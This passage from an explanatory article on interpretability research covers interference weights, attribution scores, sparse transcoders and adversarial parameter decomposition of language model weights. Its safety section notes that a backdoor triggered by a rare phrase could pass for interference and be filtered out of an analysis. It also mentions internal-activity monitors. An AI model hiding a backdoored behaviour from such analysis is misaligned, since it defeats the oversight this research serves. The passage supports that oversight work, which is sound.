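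Causal tests are less prone to this problem. A random network has no systematic preference for "are" after "The parents", so a circuit has no behaviour to reproduce, and the denominator in the faithfulness formula is close to zero. But the pruning results mentioned at the start show that an unrestricted search can still create a behaviour in random weights by choosing which connections to keep. Ranking the parts of a trained model by their effect on something the model already does leaves much less room for this.

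Researchers can also compare a circuit with random circuits in the same trained model. Claudia Shi, Nicolas Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned this comparison into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. The tests check whether the circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour disappears without it, and whether each of its parts is necessary. Of the six published circuits they tested, the ones built into a model by hand passed, as they should. The circuits discovered in trained transformers, including the names circuit, met the criteria to varying degrees.

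## Can circuits be read from the weights alone?

Researchers found all the circuits in the previous section by running a model on chosen prompts, so each circuit explains what the model does on those or similar prompts. The weights are the same for every input, so if researchers could read circuits directly from them, they could predict how the model would behave in untested situations.

An attribution graph for a single prompt avoids most of the difficulty, because inactive features contribute nothing to the graph, however large their virtual weights are. If a hundred features are active at a token position, there are at most about 5,000 pairs to consider. A description that holds for all inputs has to cover every pair of features. For ten million features, that means up to 50 trillion virtual weights, and almost none of them are exactly zero.

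Many of the weights between features are interference weights, which are useless or harmful to the model and exist only because so many connections share a few dimensions. Even someone with a perfect list of a model's features would find these interference weights mixed in with the useful connections.

### Interference in a toy network

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied the problem in a network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to restore them:

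$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

This is the network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, but Olah and colleagues treat it as 100 simple circuits that each copy one feature. The virtual weights between features are the entries of $U = W^\top W$. Ideally, the 100 diagonal entries of $U$ would be 1 and the other 9,900 entries would be 0.

No choice of $W$ can achieve this, because the ideal matrix has rank 100 and $U$ has rank 20 at most. If the diagonal entries are all 1, the root-mean-square size of the others for $N$ features in $D$ dimensions is at least

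$$\sqrt{\frac{N-D}{D(N-1)}}$$

which is 0.20 here. So 100 useful connections come with thousands of useless ones.

In this network, the useful weights are larger than the rest and easy to pick out. When Olah and colleagues trained a second copy from a different random start, the useful weights were again clearly positive, but the interference weights were unrelated to those in the first copy.

In a real one-layer language model studied earlier, one feature responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Its useful and useless connections to output tokens overlap in size. To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues trained a network to compute $\text{ReLU}(Ax + v)$, where the nonzero entries of the random matrix $A$ lie between 0 and 1, so some of the real connections are weak. With 128 features in 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped so much that no size threshold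 could separate them. Finding these settings took some searching, and not all of the realistic properties remained when the network was trained to convergence.

Some interference weights are also likely to be very large. A connection between two features that never occur together has no effect on the loss, so training does not push it to be small. Another network had two groups of 100 features, and the two groups were never active at the same time. The virtual weights between the groups varied more than those within a group, and some had very large negative values.

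Size doesn't identify an interference weight, so another definition is needed. Olah and colleagues give two. Under the first, interference is the observed virtual weight minus the ideal weight, which is the weight it would have if the features didn't have to share dimensions. If the ideal weight is 1 and the observed one is 0.8, the interference is −0.2. Under the second, a virtual weight is real if removing it raises the loss, and interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. Only the first definition allows a weight to be partly real.

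The first definition is difficult to apply because nobody knows a language model's ideal weights. Working them out from the compressed weights, as in compressed sensing, would require the compressed weights to be a sum of contributions from each circuit. Olah and colleagues give a counterexample to that assumption. Suppose two features have the directions +1 and −1 on the same axis, and a layer has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both features, but adding the weights of two doubling circuits would give 4.

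### A language model with every connection written out

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied the second definition to a transformer they trained on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. The model has one layer, four attention heads, 1,024 neurons, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. It has no layer normalisation, so every path through it is a fixed product of matrices.

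They then replaced the MLP with a transcoder that has 4,096 features, and multiplied out the matrices along every path. The vocabulary has 4,096 tokens and a text can have 1,024 positions, so there are 5,120 possible inputs. The result is six families of virtual weights:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Current token or position → output token | 21.0 million |
| Current token or position → feature | 21.0 million |
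| Feature → output token | 16.8 million |
| Attended token or position → output token (four heads) | 83.9 million |
| Attended token or position → feature (four heads) | 83.9 million |
| Pair of tokens or positions → attention score (four heads) | 104.9 million |

With a correction for the transcoder's error, these 331 million weights reproduce the original model exactly. They outnumber the original parameters by more than 100 to 1, so training couldn't have set each one separately.

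The training text includes academic titles in capitals, and the model can finish ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

This weight is the dot product of two vectors, the embedding of "IN" and the unembedding of "utions". Training can't shrink it without changing at least one of them, and each also helps determine thousands of other weights. This connection doesn't involve the transcoder, so a badly chosen set of features can't be the cause.

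The model still gets the word right because the prediction is a sum over several paths. The direct path as a whole, which includes the position, gives its highest score to " Mrs". The attention path scores "ely" highest, and the MLP path scores "ATION" highest. "E" isn't the top token for any path, but all three give it a fairly high score.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measure two things about each virtual weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. It approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the model's output with and without the weight. For a weight $w$ that acts directly on the logit of token $j$, it is

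$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac12\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source, $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training text. The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is tiny if the token is implausible anyway. Adding 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 20% scores 0.08 on that input. Adding 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.000002, which is 40,000 times less.

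Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so a negative value means that the weight does harm. For the same kind of weight, the change on one input is

$$\Delta\ell = \ln\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + \begin{cases} sw & \text{if } j \text{ is the correct token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 20%. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.86 if that token is correct and lowers it by 0.14 if not. Most weights help on some inputs and hurt on others, so finding out whether a weight helps on average takes a lot of text.

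The weight from "IN" to "utions" is an exception. "utions" is never the correct token after "IN", so only the logarithm remains, which is always negative for a positive weight. The weight therefore makes the loss slightly worse every time it acts.

Turner and colleagues computed effectiveness for all 331 million weights over about 537 million tokens. Measuring helpfulness takes a lot of compute for weights that don't act directly on the output, so they measured it for only a random sample of 7,765 weights, using a billion tokens.

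### When the largest weights mislead

The "utions" weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, the top entries were plausible continuations in capitals, with "T" first and "E" second.

Sorting by effectiveness isn't always necessary. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest virtual weights already point to Chinese punctuation and pieces of Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. But for a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, the largest weights promote Arabic script and are ineffective and harmful. Sorting moves them down the list, but other harmful weights remain mixed in with the helpful ones near the top.

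In one case, a feature's largest weights suggested the wrong mechanism. The feature is strongly active only on newlines, mostly in lists of declarations in computer code. Its direct weight from the newline token is small, and its largest positive direct weights come from token positions, as if it tracked position in the text. But position also affects the feature through attention, in almost exactly the opposite way, so the two effects add up to a roughly constant offset.

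Attention to earlier pieces of code, such as "public", activates the feature. Other whitespace tokens receive about as much of this input as newlines do, but their direct weights to the feature are strongly negative, so they need much more of it to activate the feature. These negative weights are among the most effective, but someone who looked only at the largest positive weights would have missed them.

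Across the whole model, the most effective weights are nearly always helpful. Turner and colleagues checked this with another 1,111 weights, chosen to include many from both ends of the effectiveness ranking. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective weights were all helpful. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight was at least about ten times as effective as any harmful one.

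### How many weights can go

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective. Removing 45% of them raised the loss on new text by only 0.00015 nats, removing 70% raised it by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. For comparison, the full model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among its 4,096 tokens. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss much more at every stage.

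But 15% of 331 million is about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When pruned to 1%, about the size of the original, the model performed much worse.

A better ranking probably wouldn't help much. In the random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average and 12.7% had no effect. Many of these averages are too close to zero to be sure of their sign, but tens of percent of the weights are still helpful when only statistically clear cases are counted. Even a perfect filter that removed nothing useful would therefore leave tens of millions of connections in a one-layer model, which is why Turner and colleagues call the model "still dense in this basis".

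They also estimated how many weights it would take to keep 90% of the summed helpfulness, a more forgiving standard because most helpful weights help very little. It would take about 8 million, or 2.43% of all the virtual weights. Keeping 99% would take about 45 million, or 13.6%. Eight million is nearly three times the original parameter count, but if each of those connections had a clear meaning, the expanded model could still be easier to understand than the original.

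The 2.43% figure is encouraging but uncertain, because it depends on the roughly 190 most helpful weights in the sample and assumes that the effects of removing single weights add up, which they generally don't. Scaled up to the whole model, the sample implies that the helpful weights together lower the loss by about 6 nats and the harmful ones raise it by about half a nat. If these effects did add up and only the most helpful 2.43% of weights were kept, losing the other helpful weights would raise the loss by about 0.6 nats, but removing the harmful ones would offset most of that increase. Nobody has tested this, because it would require measuring the helpfulness of every weight.

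### Why a different basis might help

Turner and colleagues attribute the remaining density mainly to their choice of units. A model can be dense when described in terms of tokens and sparse when described in terms of something else. They suggest a rule such as "tokens that end a word lead to tokens that begin one". If there are 1,000 tokens of the first kind and 1,500 of the second, connecting them directly takes 1.5 million virtual weights, all of them helpful. Adding one unit for "a word has just ended" reduces this to 2,500 weights. The block of 1.5 million weights has rank one, like the two-by-two matrix of ones at the start.

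No one has found such a basis for the whole model. Cammarata argues that researchers can study a network's own neurons instead, but even neurons with a single meaning interfere with one another, because they share the residual stream. Turner and colleagues expect the same problem in methods that split the weights into simple components, because those components also write to and read from the stream.

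Even a sparse set of helpful weights would not explain everything on its own. An attention head divides its attention among tokens in proportions that add up to one, so attending more to one token means attending less to the others. Suppose a head attends strongly to programming keywords but copies nothing from them. Its weights for keywords would seem to do nothing, yet a keyword would stop the head from doing whatever it does on ordinary text. Finding this effect requires comparing the attention scores with each other.

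### Cheaper measures for large models

Neither measure scales well to a large model. Olah and colleagues tested substitutes that are easier to compute in their toy networks, including the size of a weight and how often it has any effect. These missed many of the real weights, but most of the missed weights contributed little, so the substitutes did better when scored by how much of the total benefit to the loss they captured.

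In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers had already found that many virtual weights join features that were never active together across millions of tokens. They therefore adjusted each weight by how often the two features occur together. The simpler of their two scores, expected residual attribution or ERA, comes from Dunefsky and colleagues' work on transcoders. The other, target-weighted version is known as TWERA. For a virtual weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$, with activations $a_i$ and $a_j$, they are

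$$\text{ERA}_{ij} = V_{ij}\;\mathbb{E}\big[a_i\,\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)\big], \qquad \text{TWERA}_{ij} = V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

where $\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)$ is 1 when feature $j$ is active and 0 otherwise. Both scores are zero if the features are never active together, however large $V_{ij}$ is.

This removes many interference weights but also some useful ones. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so an important inhibitory connection gets a score of zero. The scores can also make weak connections look strong. A virtual weight of 0.02 multiplied by a co-activation term of 10 gives 0.2, while a weight of 0.5 multiplied by 0.1 gives only 0.05. Effectiveness avoids some of these errors, but Turner and colleagues found that it mostly agrees with this kind of score, and they expect finding better bases to help more than improving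 the scores.

The scores do have practical uses. Goel, Kauvar and Turner, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), describe two features that both respond to the word "green" and promote similar tokens. By TWERA, the first connects mainly to features for hexadecimal colour codes and the second to features for naming colours. Suppressing the second feature changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from "Green" to "Red". Suppressing the first had no effect on that answer, but it changed the answer to "What is the hex value of green?" from the code for green to the code for blue.

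A broader test used ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each feature most, 0.381 when it also saw the downstream connections, and 0.355 when it also saw the tokens that each feature promotes. The connections are informative, but they are far from enough to predict reliably what a feature does.

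### Training for few connections

One can train the replacement model to have few connections instead of filtering them afterwards. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* (Drori, 2025) gives every virtual weight between features an on-off switch. The switches are set during training and then stay the same for every input, so the remaining connections describe the model in general rather than its behavior on one prompt.

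Training penalises active connections and rewards accurate reconstruction of the original model's activations. It also keeps the sparse version close to an ordinary set of transcoders and autoencoders that read the original activations directly. Without that requirement, the sparse version could reproduce the activations through a different mechanism from the original model's. The sparse version still takes its attention proportions from the original model and doesn't explain them.

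Drori tested the method on Pythia-70m, which has six layers. Reconstruction improved with more connections but remained poor, because even ordinary autoencoders and transcoders trained with the same settings did poorly. Even with every switch on, the sparse version did worse than these, because each layer passed its errors to the next. During training, many features also stopped responding to any input. This happened in ordinary transcoders trained with the same code too, but it was worse in the sparse version.

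Many of the connections made sense. For example, a feature for capitalised words after "of" had its strongest connections from features for "of". But it had 169 incoming connections, and most seemed to come from features for "of" in slightly different contexts, where a single general feature would have been enough. Turner and colleagues' tokens have the same problem, because a simple rule needs many connections when the units are too narrow. Adding broader units isn't a simple fix, because a model may use "animal" in one computation and "elephant" in another, and a dictionary that contains both would count part of the same signal twice.

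Drori drew no firm conclusion about the approach from these results and doubted that the connections gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary autoencoders. Memory is another obstacle, because the number of switches grows with the square of the number of features.

### Can safety research ignore interference weights?

The answer may depend on what researchers are worried about. One hypothesis is that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. An attacker can look for inputs that activate unusual combinations of features, including pairs that never occur together in ordinary text. A useless connection between two such features could then have a large effect. Anyone protecting a model from attack therefore has to account for interference weights.

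Alignment researchers mainly want to know whether a model has learned harmful goals or strategies. Olah and colleagues think these researchers can probably ignore interference weights, or at least that these weights matter much less than real ones. Interference weights don't lower the loss, so there is no training pressure to build a strategy out of them. Turner and colleagues' results are consistent with this for ordinary text, where the weights with the most influence on the output are overwhelmingly helpful. But Olah and colleagues aren't fully convinced, and write that the claim "warrants serious scrutiny". They also think that whether we can understand models globally may depend on it.

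One reason for doubt is that effectiveness and helpfulness are averages over the training data. Suppose a connection lowers the loss by 5 nats, but on only one token in a billion. Its average helpfulness is $5 \times 10^{-9}$ nats, about a third of what each weight in Turner and colleagues' model would contribute if all contributed equally. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a rare phrase, could look like this, and a filter might discard it as interference. Similarly, if pruning raises the average loss by 0.01 nats, the increase could be negligible on every token or 5 nats on one token in 500.

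The argument also assumes that harmful behaviour comes from something the model learned because it was useful in training. A model working as an agent may encounter situations very different from its training data, where interference could push it towards a harmful action that training never favoured. Someone who had left the interference weights out of the analysis would not have predicted that action, whether or not it counts as misalignment. Leaving them out seems reasonable when explaining a model's ordinary behaviour, but much less so when trying to show that a model is safe on every input.

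### Anthropic's change of priorities

Some of the largest interpretability teams have since moved away from trying to explain models completely. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems more directly relevant to safety.

Anthropic's team, which did most of the work on interference weights, described a similar change a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team's main goal used to be to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has put more emphasis on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

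Besides the difficulty of the old goal, Lindsey points to a growing need for interpretability in current safety work. Models increasingly solve tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems, and investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was representing internally when it acted. Methods that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more tractable than a full account of its mechanisms. Anthropic already bases production monitors on them, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

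## Can the weights be split into the parts that each input uses?

If sparse pathways run through dense matrices, we should be able to write a model's weights as a sum of simple, fixed components, only a few of which matter on any one input. Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that search for such a sum. It is easy to construct a component that fits one input, so these methods look for a single set of components that works across a large body of text.

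### From attributions to an adversary

Dan Braun and others introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025, in the same paper as the 50-neuron toy network discussed earlier. It used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output, and trained the components so that the few with the highest estimates were enough to reproduce the model's output. Each component was as large as the model, so a hundred components took a hundred times the model's memory.

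In June 2025, Lucius Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey reduced the computation this takes with stochastic parameter decomposition. They split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and tested which pieces mattered by ablating them at random. Random ablation was enough for toy models. But they later found that on language models, a carefully chosen set of ablations could make the decomposed model worse than random guessing, even though random ablations did little harm.

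The third version trains against such chosen ablations. It is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, and comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which Bushnaq and seven colleagues published in May 2026. They set four requirements:

- The components add up to the model's weights.
- As few components as possible matter on any one input.
- The components that matter are sufficient, whichever of the others are present.
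- Each component is as simple as possible.

For each weight matrix $W$, the decomposition has the form

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

where $V_c$ is the direction that component $c$ reads and $U_c$ is the direction it writes. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact.

Singular value decomposition also writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one components, but its reading directions have to be perpendicular, and it takes no account of which inputs occur. Suppose a matrix only ever receives two inputs, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and turns them into $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. It splits neatly into two components:

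$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\\0&1.25\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The first component gives zero on the second input, and the second component gives zero on the first input, so each input uses only one component. The right singular vectors of the same matrix point along $(1,-2)$ and $(2,1)$, and each input overlaps with both. A researcher who used singular vectors would therefore conclude that each input needs the whole matrix.

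VPD can also split a matrix into more components than its rank, which singular value decomposition can't do. The extra components would be necessary if a model ran more circuits than it has dimensions.

### How the training works

A separate network, the causal importance function, looks at the model's activations and gives every component a number $g$ between 0 and 1 at every token position. A value of 1 means that the component has to stay, and 0 means that any part of it can go. Training then runs the model with each component multiplied by a mask:

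$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

If $g$ is 1, the mask is 1 whatever $r$ is. If $g$ is 0, the mask equals $r$, so the component may be absent, present or anything in between. The masked model must still give nearly the same predictions as the original.

The choice of $r$ makes the test strict. Setting every $r$ to zero would only check that the unimportant components can all be removed at once. Suppose one component adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so this weaker test would classify both as unimportant, even though removing either one alone would change the prediction.

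A lookup table would also pass the weaker test. One could build a separate component for each training text that reproduces the model's output on that text, and mark it as important only there. With all the other components switched off, the output would match the model's exactly. When $r$ switches some of them back on, their outputs add to the correct one, and the total no longer matches.

Testing every value of $r$ for thousands of components is impossible, so Bushnaq and colleagues use two kinds of sample. In the first, each $r$ is a random number. The second is adversarial, using gradient ascent to find values that make the predictions as wrong as possible. Restarting this search on every batch would be slow, so they keep the values from the previous batch and take three more gradient ascent steps.

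The full training loss has five terms:

| Term | What it penalises | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changed predictions when the adversary picks $r$ | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changed predictions when $r$ is random | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | Many important components at one position | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Components that are important at many positions | 0.0001 |
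| Remainder size | A large $\Delta$ | 10,000,000 |

The last coefficient is so large because it multiplies the average squared entry of $\Delta$, which is tiny. Training treats $\Delta$ as never important, so the masks can remove it at any time.

The importance minimality penalty sums $g^p$ over all components, where $g$ is a component's importance and $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the sum at $p = 2$, but about 0.4 at $p = 0.4$. The penalty on small importances is therefore much larger towards the end of training, and it pushes them to zero.

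The frequency term addresses a gap in the simplicity requirement, which is that two unrelated circuits can sometimes add up to a single rank-one matrix. Importance minimality gives no reason to separate them, because each half would be important whenever its own circuit runs. If $s_c$ is the sum of $g^p$ for component $c$ over a batch, the frequency term penalizes the component by $s_c \log_2(1+s_c)$, divided by the number of positions. A batch has 32,768 positions, so a component that is fully important at half of them has an $s_c$ of 16,384 and a logarithm of about 14. Two components that are each fully important at a quarter of the positions have the same total $s_c$, but a logarithm of about 13, so splitting gives a slightly lower penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula largely by trial and error, and don't claim that it is the best measure of simplicity.

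In practice, the penalties still allow mechanisms that a model uses at nearly every position. In the decomposed model, one query component is important at 96.7% of positions and one key component at 99.8%.

### Fewer components than the rank allows

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They allotted 38,912 components to its 24 weight matrices. After training, 9,972 were still "alive", meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) were important at each token position, or about 8.5 per matrix.

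A sum of $n$ rank-one components has rank at most $n$, so we can compare these counts with the maximum rank of the matrices. That maximum is 768 for each of the 24 matrices, or 4,608 per layer and 18,432 in total.

| Layer | Alive components | Share of maximum total rank | Important per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 80% | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18% | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 42% | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 75% | 92.0 |
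| All | 9,972 | 54% | 205.0 |

Layer 1 is the most striking case, with only 15 alive components in its query matrix, 48 in its key matrix, 97 in its output matrix and 226 in its value matrix. The query matrix could have a rank of 768, but the part that the decomposition identifies as useful has a rank of at most 15. Most of the high rank in this layer therefore looks left over from random initial weights rather than required by the model's behaviour. This agrees with the earlier finding that a penalty during training could halve a model's effective rank with little loss of performance.

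Layers 0 and 3, by contrast, seem to use most of their available rank, but only a small part of it at a time. Their matrices contain thousands of components, and on average fewer than a hundred are used on each token. The sparse-pathway argument predicts this combination of high rank and sparse use.

The decomposition had room for more than twice as many components as the total rank, but the number of alive components was about half the total rank. The total therefore gives no sign of many more circuits than dimensions, although a single matrix in layer 0 or 3 could still have more components than its rank.

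These counts probably understate what the weights contain. A component that stores one memorised passage might matter at fewer than one position in a million, and would then count as dead. The dead components and $\Delta$ are also still part of the weights, because training only requires that removing them has little effect, not that they are zero.

The decomposition also gives a rough measure of how long a description of the whole model would be. Each component is a pair of vectors, which together contain 1,536 numbers if the component comes from an attention matrix and 3,840 if it comes from an MLP matrix. The 205 components in use at one position contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, or 1–3% of the model's 28 million weights. All 9,972 components contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, so the full list may be no shorter than the weights. In layer 1, the components contain about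 a third as many numbers as the layer's weights.

The decomposition also needs a causal importance function to identify which components matter on a given input. Based on its published dimensions, this function has about 540 million parameters, 19 times as many as the matrices it describes, though it isn't part of the explanation of the model. Training the decomposition took about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model.

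### How well the components reproduce the model

The original model has a loss of 2.71. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the decomposed model with several kinds of mask, always without $\Delta$, and compared each loss with the original model's training curve. A score of 12%, for instance, means that the decomposed model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training compute.

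| Components running | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All 38,912 | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The two measures differ so much because the loss falls very slowly late in training. A loss gap of 0.01 corresponds to nearly a fifth of the training compute. The masked versions recover only 8% to 27% of that compute, so the important components reproduce a model that has learned the common patterns of text but lacks much of what the full model learned later. The only comparable figure that Bushnaq and colleagues know of is 10%, for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder. They warn that such comparisons assume the two models used their compute about equally well.

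VPD can be compared more directly with transcoders, the usual alternative. With standard training, transcoders for the model's four MLPs damaged its predictions more than VPD did when the same number of units was active. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the model's final output, as VPD is, VPD's advantage disappeared. In one setting, transcoders with an average of 16 active features per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

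Some of those transcoders had trained on the original residual stream, and others on a stream that contained the errors of earlier transcoders. When each kind ran on the other's stream, the damage became 3 to 20 times as large, because the transcoders had partly learned to correct one another's errors instead of imitating the MLPs. VPD's loss rose by 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition.

The number of VPD components active at least once per million tokens also stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 over an eightfold range of capacity. The number of transcoder features grew roughly in line with capacity, because broad features split into narrower ones. VPD's stable count is good evidence that it isn't building a lookup table.

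### Why the model predicts "her"

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. To find the circuit, Bushnaq and colleagues froze the components and searched for the smallest set that still predicts "her" at this position. They first searched without an adversary and found six components, which form two pathways.

One pathway carries the information that the subject is female. At "princess", a component in layer 0's MLP input matrix reads the word's embedding and passes a signal to a component in the output matrix that is also active on female names. This second component writes to the residual stream, where a component of layer 3's value matrix reads the result. A final component, in layer 3's attention output matrix, moves it to the position of "lost" and raises the score of "her". The other pathway has two components in layer 2's MLP, one that responds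 to verbs such as "lost" and one that promotes pronouns that could follow them.

The first pathway is a small example of a sparse circuit in dense, layer-specific weights. Layer 0 writes a signal that layer 3 reads, and the four matrices involved are all dense and differ from one another. The pathway is also active in the original model. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pathway's last component from that model, the top prediction changed to "his".

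The six components alone predicted "her" with a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 originally. This increase is suspicious, because a part of the model that does better than the whole must be leaving out something that normally competes with the answer. Adding random amounts of the other components raised the probability further, to 0.969. But when an adversary chose the amounts, the probability fell below 0.0005 after four steps.

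Searching again with the adversary gave a circuit of 150 components. The same two pathways remained the strongest, and many of the other components presumably suppress competing predictions. Against the adversary, this circuit gave "her" a probability of 0.443, so it is more complete than before but still incomplete. For "The prince lost", the same method found 160 components, 95 of which were also in the princess circuit at the same positions. The shared components included the pathway from the verb but not the one for femaleness. "His" seems to be the default, since the six-component circuit for the prince predicted "his" even on the princess prompt.

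A second case shows more clearly why the adversary matters. After "<u,v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. A search without the adversary found a circuit of 14 components, and a search with it found one of 158. Removing layer 1's attention output components at that position from the original model reduced the probability to 0.015. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the same components from the larger circuit. The probability fell to 0.021 under the adversary, close to the original model's result, but stayed near 1 when they switched off every component outside the circuit instead.

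Bushnaq and colleagues think that most earlier work on finding circuits has this problem, because it looks for the fewest parts that preserve an answer and doesn't let an adversary choose what happens to the rest. If they are right, many published circuits are too small by a large factor. The comparison isn't exact, though, because researchers who hold the rest of a model at its average activity are looking for the parts that carry the information that decides between two answers. The six components may be a fair account of those parts, even though they poorly describe what the model needs to predict "her".

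Even the larger circuits aren't full explanations. Each edge is a gradient-based estimate of how strongly one component influenced another on one prompt. It doesn't give the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone.

### Attention without heads

Most circuit research treats attention heads as units, but VPD's components can extend across all the heads in a layer, and in layer 1 most of them do. The two nearly always-active components mentioned earlier together direct attention to recent tokens. Removing the query component of this pair greatly reduced this attention in every head that had it, while removing other query components one at a time made almost no visible difference.

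Another query component in the same layer responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It becomes important mainly when "it" or "there" came earlier, as in "there is", through two key components, one for "it" and one that responds most strongly to "there". This mechanism is crude, and sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence. It would be hard to see in a diagram of heads, because it takes up a small part of two heads that also do other things.

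### Editing one component

If components are real parts of the model, changing one should have a specific and predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". The edit couldn't apply to every colon, because colons have many other uses. They found six components in layer 2's MLP output matrix that were active on the first character of an emoticon and hardly anywhere else, even on the same characters in other contexts.

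They picked one of the six and replaced its writing direction with the direction that promotes the token "o":

$$W' = W - \Big(U_c + \alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o\rVert}\Big)V_c^\top$$

Here $u_o$ is the unembedding vector for "o" and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because this component's reading is negative on emoticons, and the two negatives cancel. The edit changes a single rank-one component, but it can alter all 2.4 million entries of the matrix in ordinary coordinates.

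The edit worked, and larger values of $\alpha$ made "o" more likely but caused more side effects elsewhere. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA adapters to make the same change. An adapter trained on 10 examples had smaller side effects than the manual edit on the text around emoticons, but not on text in general. One trained on 947 examples had smaller side effects on both. So the manual edit is competitive only when examples are scarce. Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that the task was favourable, because they chose it after seeing that a few components dealt only with emoticons.

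### How strong should the adversary be?

The most serious weakness is that a stronger adversary breaks the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence of the predictions from the original model's as the adversary took more steps. It was 0.83 after 20 steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Setting all of the model's weight matrices to zero gives about 67. So some ways of removing supposedly unimportant components destroy most of what the model does.

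They reply that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. In a network that runs many circuits in superposition, every inactive circuit adds a little noise, and the noise normally cancels. If 400 inactive circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 to some value, the total is typically about 0.2. An adversary that removes only the negative contributions raises it to about 2. This would ruin the output, although none of the 400 circuits does anything useful on that input.

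To limit this, the adversary in these tests must use one value of $r$ per component for a whole batch of 128 texts, so it can't adapt to the noise in each text. This makes the results at 160 and 320 steps harder to dismiss, since a single set of removals spoiled the predictions on average across the batch. But the adversary had nearly 39,000 values to adjust, so it may still have exploited chance features of that batch.

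Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a decomposition is robust enough if it survives the ablations people would want to make in practice. They say they don't know how much robustness is needed for explanations of single inputs to add up to an explanation of the model, but they suspect that much more is achievable than they have reached. Their standard seems reasonable for studying or editing typical behaviour. It is less reassuring for rare inputs, where components that look unimportant on average might matter.

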